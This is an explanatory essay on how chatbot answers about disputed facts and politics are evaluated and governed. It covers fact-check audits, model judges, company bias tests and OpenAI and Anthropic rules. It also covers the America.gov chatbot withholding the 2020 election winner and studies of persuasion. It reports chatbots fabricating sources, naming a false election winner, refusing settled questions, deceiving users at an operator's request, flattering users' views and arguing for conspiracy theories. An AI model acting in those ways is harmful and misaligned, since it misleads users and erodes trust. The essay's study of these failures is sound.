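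The scoring method matters even when two organizations use the same answer key. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran, along with its fact-checks. NPR asked six chatbots two questions about each narrative and left out malicious requests. The chatbots debunked the narratives about three quarters of the time. To count as a debunk, a reply had to open with a correct answer or challenge the premise, analyze the premise or its sources accurately, and reach the right conclusion. NPR counted mixed replies as failures. Google objected that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links.

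In one such mixed reply, Meta AI said that the French magazine *Le Point* had reported that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. The magazine never published that story. The reply included a warning that official confirmation was missing, but only in the sixth paragraph. NPR was right not to call the reply a debunk, because the attribution to *Le Point* is false regardless of the caveat.

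### Which items are plainly false?

Anyone can check whether *Le Point* published a story. NewsGuard's July 2025 audit used a claim about Cargolux cargo flights to Iran, which flight records can settle (Talbot and Olson, 2025, *AI False Claims Monitor*). NewsGuard's ratings of news sites would have been a poor substitute for those records, because outlets it had scored 75 and 100 out of 100 had carried the claim.

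Other items depend on wording. *Full list of prompts and an example of a request* (Alyukov and colleagues, 2025) includes prompts about NATO forces in Ukraine and US "biolabs". The US has paid for work at public-health laboratories in Ukraine, but there is no good evidence that it ran a weapons program there. So "Does the US fund laboratories in Ukraine?" and "Does the US have biolabs in Ukraine?" may call for different answers if the reader takes "biolab" to mean a weapons site. The key should record which meaning the judges should use.

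An audit can also be slanted even when every entry in its answer key is correct. NewsGuard's *False Claim Fingerprints Process* says that analysts find claims by monitoring widely read news sources and known publishers of falsehoods. If they watched one party's websites more closely, they would collect more of that party's falsehoods, and chatbots would appear to repeat that party's errors more often. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Newsmax, a Trump-friendly television network whose website NewsGuard scores at 20 out of 100, accuses the company of targeting conservative media. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission also investigated NewsGuard, but closed the case in April 2026 after settling with three advertising agencies.

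NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells its own AI answering service, which draws on its catalog of false claims, and promotes it by citing how often rival chatbots fail the audits. This doesn't show that any particular entry is wrong, but it is a reason to want similar tests from other organizations. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) ran one in August and found that several chatbots gave it misinformation about false claims, even after it had published articles on them. Like NewsGuard, Full Fact chose the claims itself, but it has different funders and watches different media.

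### The US government's test of DeepSeek

In autumn 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation finding that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as US models did. The commerce secretary presented the evaluation as evidence that American AI was ahead and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. A government that regards China as a rival decided what counted as a Chinese narrative and which answers echoed one.

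The finding may still be right, but calling a claim inaccurate is different from calling it misleading. Two invented test items illustrate this. "Nobody died when troops cleared central Beijing in June 1989" is plainly false, no matter who writes the answer key. "Taiwan has been part of China since ancient times" combines a claim about history with one about sovereignty. A grader can check the history, since the Qing dynasty annexed the island only in 1684. The sovereignty claim is a matter of law and politics, and the US government has a stake in it.

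A fourfold gap made up of items like the first would show that DeepSeek's models get more facts wrong, but a gap that came mostly from items like the second would mainly show that they describe a dispute in Beijing's terms rather than Washington's. Graders from a country outside the dispute could measure how much of the gap is factual by scoring the two kinds of item separately.

### Models as judges of political text

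Developers increasingly use models as graders because people are slow and expensive, but models and people don't always agree on political text. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares three model judges with three human volunteers on 100 responses from the part of the experiment where the model judges agreed least. The volunteers rated each response from −3 (extreme left) to +3 (extreme right). The correlation between the average human and average model scores was 0.63, so the models' scores accounted for about 39% of the variation in the human scores. Because all the volunteers came from the researchers' own lab, a broader group might have agreed with the models more or less.

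Model judges may agree with one another and still share a bias. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judges whose own answers had placed them at the left, the right and near the center of the models tested. Agreement between them, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.84 to 0.91. The judges also scored three control texts on a scale where positive numbers mean left-leaning. The left-wing text averaged 50 and the right-wing text −62, but the balanced text averaged 15.5 instead of zero.

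The judges' scores were closest together on the balanced text, where the judges appear to have been off-center. But the researchers decided that the text was balanced, and if it leaned slightly to the left without their noticing, the judges were right. Adding more judges of the same kind would not help determine whether the judges or the text was off-center.

A larger panel wouldn't do much for accuracy either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested majority votes among model judges and found little benefit, because the judges' errors weren't independent. By the study's formula, if three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, their majority is right 71% of the time, compared with 78% for independent judges. Irrelevant details can also change a verdict. When the researchers swapped the order of two answers, the smallest judge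 changed its choice 32% of the time, and one of the strongest did so about 15% of the time.

Comparing two answers can make the judge's own politics matter less. *Poli-Bias* (2026) used Claude to score pairs of responses to the same request about two countries in conflict. It counted a refusal as bias only if the model refused for one country and not the other. The researchers then repeated the scoring with a judge from another developer, hid the countries' names, and had two people rate 50 pairs without seeing the models' scores. The main conclusions held up. This design can't detect a model that treats two countries alike when the facts are different. If only one of them shelled a city, an account that blames both equally is wrong, but the comparison would show no bias.

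### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure political bias

OpenAI published its method for measuring political bias in October 2025. It wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded in tones from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A GPT-5 model graded the answers for five faults: stating political opinions as the model's own, amplifying the user's slant, covering only one side, dismissing the user's view, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed any sign of bias. OpenAI supplied the questions, the definition of bias, the grader and the models being tested.

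Anthropic followed in November 2025 with 1,350 pairs of requests that approach a topic from opposing political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were equally helpful, whether they acknowledged opposing views and whether the model refused. Sonnet 4.5 itself scored 94% for even-handedness, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97% and Grok 4 at 96%, and ahead of GPT-5 at 89% and Llama 4 at 66%. Anthropic presumably did not design the test to flatter its own model, since two competitors scored higher.

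Anthropic also tried GPT-5 as the grader. It agreed with Claude on 92% of the samples, whereas human raters agreed with one another on 85%. The models may have applied the instructions more carefully than people do. They may also have picked up similar habits from similar training text, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence of correct grading than it seems.

Neither company was measuring truth. A model asked for one essay arguing that Biden won in 2020 and another arguing that Trump did would score perfectly for even-handedness if the two were equally detailed and confident, although one would be false. The tests are better suited to questions such as whether taxes should rise, where people who accept the same facts still disagree.

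Users' politics also affect how much slant they see in an answer, but so does the text itself. In 2025 Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had more than 10,000 Americans rate answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all of the models' answers, though Republicans saw a stronger one. Both groups saw less slant when the researchers had instructed the models to be neutral. Perceived slant doesn't measure error, though, because a true statement such as "Biden won in 2020" may still seem left-leaning to a reader.

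### Is hallucination only in the eye of the evaluator?

This disagreement might suggest that an answer is a hallucination only because an evaluator calls it one. One test case is the reply "Trump won in 2020, but I'm not certain of that."

| Rule | Label for the reply |
|---|---|
| Alansari and colleagues | An error but not a hallucination, because the model expressed doubt |
| NewsGuard | Misinformation, because the reply repeats a false claim with only a caveat |
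| NPR | A complete failure, because nothing in the reply challenges the claim |

Kim and colleagues argue that a confident falsehood is more dangerous than a hedged one because it gives the reader no cue to check. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that a caveat does little for someone who must scroll past several repetitions of the falsehood to reach it. An engineer who wants a model to admit doubt and an editor who wants to stop a rumor can reasonably prefer different labels.

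But none of the three rules makes "Trump won" correct. They differ on whether doubt excuses a false statement and on what to call the result. The evaluator's choice of rule doesn't change what happens when someone acts on an answer. If a voter relies on a false registration deadline and sends in the form three days late, the election office will reject it.

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues checked an answer key and found errors, which would also be impossible if the strong claim were true.

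A defender could fall back on the claim that evaluators share conventions about evidence, and that calling an answer key faulty only means that it breaks those conventions. This is harder to refute, because any evidence against it would also rely on some convention. But it is a much weaker claim, because a convention can require judges to check the ballots without determining what the ballots show. Republican politicians commissioned the Arizona review, and its hand count still found more votes for Biden than for Trump.

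The claim is closest to right for words such as "misleading", "balanced" and "fair", because judges who know all the facts can still disagree about how much a true sentence insinuates. For those items, honest reporting includes the spread of verdicts and who the judges were.

High agreement on settled items shows that the judges understood the rule and that others with the same instructions would probably produce the same labels. Labels must be repeatable in this way to compare two models or tell whether a new version has improved. But high agreement doesn't show that the labels are correct. Two people who marked answers against a flat-Earth pamphlet could reach a kappa of 1. In September 2026, two computer scientists using an answer key that listed 3-SAT as taking exponential time would both have marked the right answer as a hallucination.

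Low agreement doesn't show that there is no right answer. Judges may disagree about the origin of COVID-19 even though the question has a true answer, and vague instructions or tired annotators can also produce a kappa of 0.2. Agreement is evidence of truth only if the judges could have reached a different result by checking the facts themselves, as the people who recounted Arizona's ballots could. Two annotators who share a verified answer mostly can't, because their job is to apply it.

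## Choosing how a model should answer disputed questions

Judges who agree that Biden won the 2020 election may still disagree about how a chatbot should answer questions about it. A developer can have the model state the best-supported answer, describe the dispute and how well supported each side is, abstain, or answer from a viewpoint that the user or the operator (the company or agency that builds a service on the model) chooses.

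| Policy | "Is the Earth flat?" | "Who won the 2020 US presidential election?" |
|---|---|---|
| State the best-supported answer | No, it is very nearly a sphere. Photographs from space show this. | Joe Biden, by 306 electoral votes to 232. Recounts and court cases left the result unchanged. |
| Describe the dispute with weights | Practically all scientists say it is round. A small movement says it is flat, but its own measurements count against it. | Biden, according to the certified results, recounts and courts. Many Republicans doubt this, mostly because of fraud claims that failed in court. |
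| Abstain | I can't help with that. An encyclopedia may be useful. | I don't discuss election results. Please see the official records. |
| Answer within a chosen frame | On the flat-Earth view, yes. The Earth is a disc with the North Pole at its center. | People who reject the official count say that Trump won and that fraud hid it. |

The direct answers in the first row give people what they asked for, and the evidence leaves no reasonable doubt about either answer. On an open question such as the origin of COVID-19, a direct answer would present the likelier explanation as a fact. A direct answer can also be too short to help a doubter. Someone who has read that the 2020 vote spikes are unexplained learns from "Biden won" only that the chatbot disagrees. A sentence about when Pennsylvania and Wisconsin let officials process postal ballots would address the objection.

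Describing the dispute works better for the origin of COVID-19, because the model can report which explanation scientists consider more likely and why the question remains open. On settled questions, though, a description can mislead even when it reports the balance of expert opinion correctly. In 2016 the psychologist Derek Koehler showed people how many experts on a panel agreed or disagreed with various statements about economics. Some participants also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those participants saw less difference between the statements that nearly all the experts accepted and the ones that divided them, even though they had seen the exact numbers. A chatbot that gives one paragraph to astronomers and another to flat-Earthers may have the same effect, even if it adds that almost every scientist agrees with the astronomers.

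Abstaining makes most sense where errors could do serious harm and a better source exists. Chatbots often get voter registration deadlines wrong, for example, but a link to the state's election office will lead a voter to the current one. But abstaining may also affect what people believe. In a 2024 experiment, Matthew DeVerna and colleagues showed Americans 40 political headlines, half of them false, with ChatGPT's verdict on each. ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but when it was unsure about one, people became more likely to believe it. The model is old by now, and expressing uncertainty is different from refusing to discuss a topic. Still, a voter who suspects fraud could easily take a refusal to name the winner of the 2020 election as a sign of a cover-up.

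People often have good reasons to want an answer written from a particular viewpoint. A novelist may need a convincing flat-Earther, and a student of the movement needs to know what its members think. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues more broadly that if the company trained models to choose which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This argument supports letting users and operators choose a moral outlook, but it applies much less to a factual matter such as a vote count, which doesn't depend on anyone's morality.

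The policy fails when readers can't see the frame. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), the company's public rules for its models, gives an example in which a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, it says no. OpenAI notes that the user may not know about the instruction but generally allows developers to do this. If the hidden instruction were to answer as someone who thinks Trump won in 2020, a user who asked who won would get a false answer. OpenAI's usage policies do prohibit some forms of intentional deception, and in ChatGPT, where people expect objectivity, outside developers may not introduce biases or omissions that would undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

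Users can also set the frame for an answer without noticing. Steve Rathje and colleagues reported in 2025 that, in experiments with 3,285 people, chatbots that validated participants' political views made those views more extreme and made participants more certain of them. Participants tended to see these chatbots as unbiased.

### The flat Earth in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI has changed its guidance on how a model should respond to a user who says the Earth is flat. *Introducing the Model Spec*, which announced the first draft of the spec in May 2024, used this case to illustrate the principle "Don't try to change anyone's mind". When the user asks whether the model knows that the Earth is flat, the ideal reply is that some people believe this, but scientists agree that the Earth is roughly a sphere. If the user then insists that it is flat, the ideal reply is "Everyone's entitled to their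 own beliefs, and I'm not here to persuade you!" OpenAI preferred this to a reply that refuses to endorse the claim and calls it a misconception that goes against well-established evidence.

The rejected reply is stiff, but it is the only one of the two second replies that mentions evidence. The draft's own rule was that when facts clash with the aim of not changing minds, the model should present the facts and acknowledge that users can believe what they want. The preferred reply keeps only the acknowledgment. A defender could point out that the model had already given the fact once, and that repeating it to someone who has just rejected it seldom helps. A company with so many users also has some reason not to campaign for its views, but giving someone a reason to think the Earth is round is hardly campaigning, and changing a person's mind that way is a proper use of information. OpenAI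 itself seemed unsure, since it specifically asked for feedback on this principle, including on "how factuality should be determined".

By October 2025, OpenAI was using "Is the Earth flat?" as its example of a factual question. The model should answer such questions with evidence from reliable sources and emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support. OpenAI distinguished these from matters of taste, such as anchovy ice cream, and from moral questions, such as euthanasia, on which the model should generally describe the considerations without taking a side. It made an exception for fundamental human rights, so the model should call slavery wrong. Where no valid opposing view exists, the model should answer plainly and without "false neutrality".

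The 2025 text kept some of the earlier reluctance. The model was not to "try to persuade the user", even about theories with no factual support, though it could argue a case if asked. The text also required the facts in an answer to stay the same however the user phrases the question. A user who insists that the Earth is flat should therefore get the same facts as one who asks whether it is, which leaves the model less room to back off as it did in 2024.

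OpenAI revised the rules again on 29 October 2026 and organized them around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. The model should still approach questions objectively by default, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer one from what it thinks they want to hear. This matters more now because the revision also tells the model how to use past conversations and memories. If a user's history is full of flat-Earth videos, the model may use it to guess which objection the user has in mind, but shouldn't treat it as a request to be told that the Earth is flat.

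Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two versions similar in philosophy and in practice. His main new complaint is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. The flat Earth example arguably has the same weakness, since it shows a model what to do when nearly everyone who knows the subject agrees. The rules also describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reported OpenAI's admission that the models "do not yet fully reflect" them.

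### When acceptance and evidence point different ways

For topics with several perspectives, the 2025 text told the model to divide its attention in proportion to each view's "level of acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance and evidence lead to the same division on the shape of the Earth, but not on the 2020 election. A 300-word answer divided according to the December 2023 poll would give 186 words to the view that Biden's win was legitimate and 114 to everyone else's views. If the model went by the evidence, nearly all of the answer would explain how officials, auditors and judges confirmed the result, with perhaps a sentence on who doubts it.

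Dividing attention by acceptance also requires deciding whose acceptance counts. An answer weighted by opinion among Republicans would give most of its space to the doubters. OpenAI's rule against false neutrality prevents this only if the model has already classified the question as having no valid opposing view. The formula for dividing attention doesn't help with that classification.

A claim can also be more widely accepted than the evidence justifies, as the Exponential Time Hypothesis was. In September 2026, a student given an answer weighted by acceptance would have read only that 3-SAT takes exponential time. An answer weighted by evidence would also have included a sentence on the lack of proof, and that sentence would have turned out to be the most useful part.

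A simpler approach would be to use evidence to decide what the model states as fact, and acceptance to decide which objections deserve a reply. A popular false claim needs an answer more urgently than an obscure one.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a set of rules it republished in a new form in January 2026, comes close to this. Anthropic wants Claude to offer balanced information on contested questions and generally not to volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. This reticence applies mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should generally say so plainly, even if some people don't want to hear it, and Anthropic's example is again the round Earth. The test doesn't depend on how many people hold a view, so the result of a fair count is still clear even if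 it is unpopular.

Claude should also basically never deceive anyone, even through technically true statements or selective framing. Claude's 2024 answer about voter fraud in Georgia would fall short of that standard because it left out the official reviews. Anthropic says that seeking the truth may require disagreeing with experts. Being willing to do so could have helped a model on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but a model that disagreed freely would be wrong more often than the experts are.

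The two companies differ more on what an operator may do. OpenAI's 2025 rules give the example of a bot called Fred, whose developer wants to hide that it runs on GPT-4. When a user asks, the approved reply is that the bot isn't sure. Anthropic also lets operators give Claude another name and keep it off certain topics, but they can't have it mislead users by lying. Claude should also tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look elsewhere. Under these rules, an operator could stop Claude from discussing the 2020 election, but couldn't have it sincerely tell users that Trump won.

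Both sets of rules allow a model to answer within a frame, as long as the frame is clear to everyone. For example, a model can explain what flat-Earthers think lies beyond the ice wall without claiming that the wall exists.

### The America.gov chatbot

On 29 September 2026 the US government launched America.gov, a website with a chatbot for questions about federal services. The chatbot uses Google's Gemini and Grok. Trump called it "damn good", but within hours journalists found that it contradicted him. ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026) attributed the contradictions to its reliance on government sources. *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the chatbot named Biden as the winner in 2020 and confirmed that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii. Weissert reported that it also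 departed from Trump's position on climate change and presidential term limits. When asked about widespread fraud in 2020, it replied that federal assessments "did not find fraud at a scale that changed the outcome". Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, posted a screenshot and called it a straight answer from the Trump administration.

At about 9:15 the next morning, Lotz asked who had won in 2020 and got a refusal. The chatbot replied that it answered only questions about government services and official information, and did not provide "political commentary, including election results". An editor in New Jersey also got refusals, while a colleague in Arkansas got the answer that Biden had won. In Florida, the answer seemed to depend on whether the question was who won or what federal sources say about who won. By late afternoon, Lotz was getting the launch-day answers again.

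The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) describes the same change in the answers about fraud. It also reports that on the day of the refusals, the chatbot still rejected Trump's claim that the country had its "worst inflation" ever under Biden, and cited the official price index.

The White House said that America.gov "will continue to be updated" to give Americans accurate and reliable federal information, but did not confirm or deny in that statement that anyone told the chatbot to stop answering. It had already told CNN fact-checker Daniel Dale on launch day that the chatbot would be updated, Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026) reported. Dale concluded that the administration appeared to have changed the chatbot, according to Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026).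 The experts who spoke to Lotz thought that nobody could know whether it had without details of how the service works.

| Explanation | What it would account for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, because the question sits on the edge of what the model treats as too political | Different answers to the same question on the same morning | Why the refusals appeared only after the first answers made news |
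| Gemini and Grok handle the question differently | Different answers in different places | The same |
| Stored answers, which the site may reuse for up to two hours | Some users still getting an old answer after a change | What produced the new answer in the first place |
| New instructions or guardrails | The timing and wording of the refusals | Why the old answers came back the same day |

David Nesting, a former technology official at the government's personnel office, suggested the first three explanations. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, agreed that chance was possible but said guardrails could also be aligning the output with what the president or his party wants.

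Chance is an unlikely explanation only if the launch-day replies were independent. If the chatbot had refused 30% of the time from the start, ten people asking independently that day would all have got an answer only about 3% of the time. But if the site stored and reused answers, it could have sent all ten people the same reply, which happened to name Biden. The explanations can also combine, since a change to the instructions would reach users unevenly while old answers were still in storage. A log of the instructions, the model and any stored copy behind each reply would show what happened. The agency that runs the site didn't immediately answer Lotz's questions about guardrails, and the chatbot replied that it could not share its internal instructions.

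### Error, caution or taking a side

Lotz's refusal didn't name a wrong winner, so it contained no false claim about the election, but its description of the chatbot's job was doubtful. The chatbot offered to answer questions about official information but classed election results as political commentary, even though the National Archives, a federal agency, publishes the 2020 electoral votes. A judge could fairly call that classification an error.

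America.gov's chatbot may also have avoided the question out of caution. A service for passports and Medicare has little reason to discuss elections, and a rule against discussing any of them would favor nobody. Asking about other election years would test this explanation. Google's AI Mode failed that test when it named the winner in 2016 and 2024 but not in 2020. The America.gov chatbot's answer on inflation is mixed evidence, because it shows that the chatbot did not consistently avoid politics, but also that it did not always avoid contradicting Trump.

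Whether the refusal took a side depends on whether we judge it by its effect or its purpose. It removed, for some users, a government statement that the president disputes, which would suit him whatever the cause. Any purpose would be found in instructions that the public can't read. OpenAI's 2025 rules treat refusing a polarizing topic as "itself a form of agenda" because silence endorses the status quo. That reasoning fits one of OpenAI's examples, a chatbot that won't discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, better than it fits America.gov. In the official American record, the status quo is that Biden won, so silence helped the claim that he didn't.

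If the only aim is to inform the user, the refusal is easier to rank. OpenAI puts a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong one. By that ranking, America.gov's refusal was worse than "Biden won, according to federal records" and better than Grok's "I believe Donald Trump won". The ranking doesn't distinguish between a model that lacks the answer and one that withholds it. A judge can preserve that distinction by labeling refusals separately and recording the reason the model gave and the related questions it did answer.

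### Federal rules on truth and neutrality

In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that tells agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them to be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favor of dogmas such as diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

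In December 2025 guidance, the White House budget office told agencies to write the principles into contracts and to obtain basic documentation about the models and a way for users to report answers that break the rules. Agencies can ask for more, such as system prompts or bias test results. The order lets vendors meet the neutrality principle partly by disclosing such information. It also allows contracts to charge vendors the cost of removing a model if the agency ends the contract because the model doesn't comply.

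Supporters see the order as ordinary quality control by a customer. It cites an image generator that changed the race of America's founders, which is a factual error by any standard, and it leaves private buyers free to choose. Critics reply that the order demands neutrality but names one side's ideas as dogma. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, urged technology companies to resist it. Critics also expect effects beyond government, because a company that sells the same model to agencies and the public may adjust it for both.

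On many questions the two principles require the same answer. "Who won in 2020?" is harder because truth-seeking requires the accurate answer, "Biden", which the president who signed the order rejects. An official who thinks Trump won could call that answer a partisan judgment, or say that the information is contradictory and the model should express uncertainty. A vendor that fears losing its contract therefore has a reason to prefer that the model refuse to answer, which offends nobody in power but doesn't answer a factual question truthfully.

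The order's text allows a reading without this conflict, in which neutrality would govern how a model handles values, and evidence alone would settle facts such as the count of electoral votes. But the wording doesn't require that reading, and the agencies that apply the order answer to the president. The neutrality principle also addresses what developers build into a model, so if an agency wrote the instruction that stopped its own chatbot from answering, it isn't clear that the vendor would have broken any rule.

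### What different answers do to people's beliefs

OpenAI's 2024 advice not to persuade flat-Earthers gives up a chance to correct a false belief if persuasion can work. Later that year, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published evidence in *Science* that it can. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, such as fraud in the 2020 election, and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to talk most of them out of it over three rounds of conversation, replying to the evidence each person had given, while a control group chatted with it about something unrelated.

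Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop was still there two months later. About a quarter of those who began as believers ended below the midpoint of the scale, so most still leaned towards the theory. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. The conversations didn't reduce belief in conspiracies that really happened, which suggests people were responding to the content rather than the chatbot's manner. In a follow-up, the effect largely disappeared when the researchers told the model to persuade without facts.

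These participants had agreed to discuss their belief in a paid study, so the result may not apply to someone who is angry with a chatbot. Still, it is evidence against the reply OpenAI once preferred, "I'm not here to persuade you", which leaves out the part of the conversation that seems to work.

Language models can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. In experiments with 2,724 Americans that Costello and colleagues reported in early 2026, the researchers told GPT-4o to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. GPT-4o raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it, and the usual safety training made little difference. Participants rated the model more favorably when it argued for the theory. An operator who gave a chatbot a hidden instruction to defend the stolen-election claim could therefore expect it to persuade some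 people.

A corrective conversation afterwards undid the new beliefs. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In their study, nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 models.

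A developer who worries about influence could therefore restrict how a model persuades people but leave it free to correct them. The model might ask the person who insists that the Earth is flat what convinced them, then answer that point with a fact they can check. It would tell the voter who asks about 2020 that Biden won, then explain the vote spikes if those are what bother them. The same rule would stop the model from arguing for either answer on the origin of COVID-19 as though it were settled, because the accurate information doesn't settle it.
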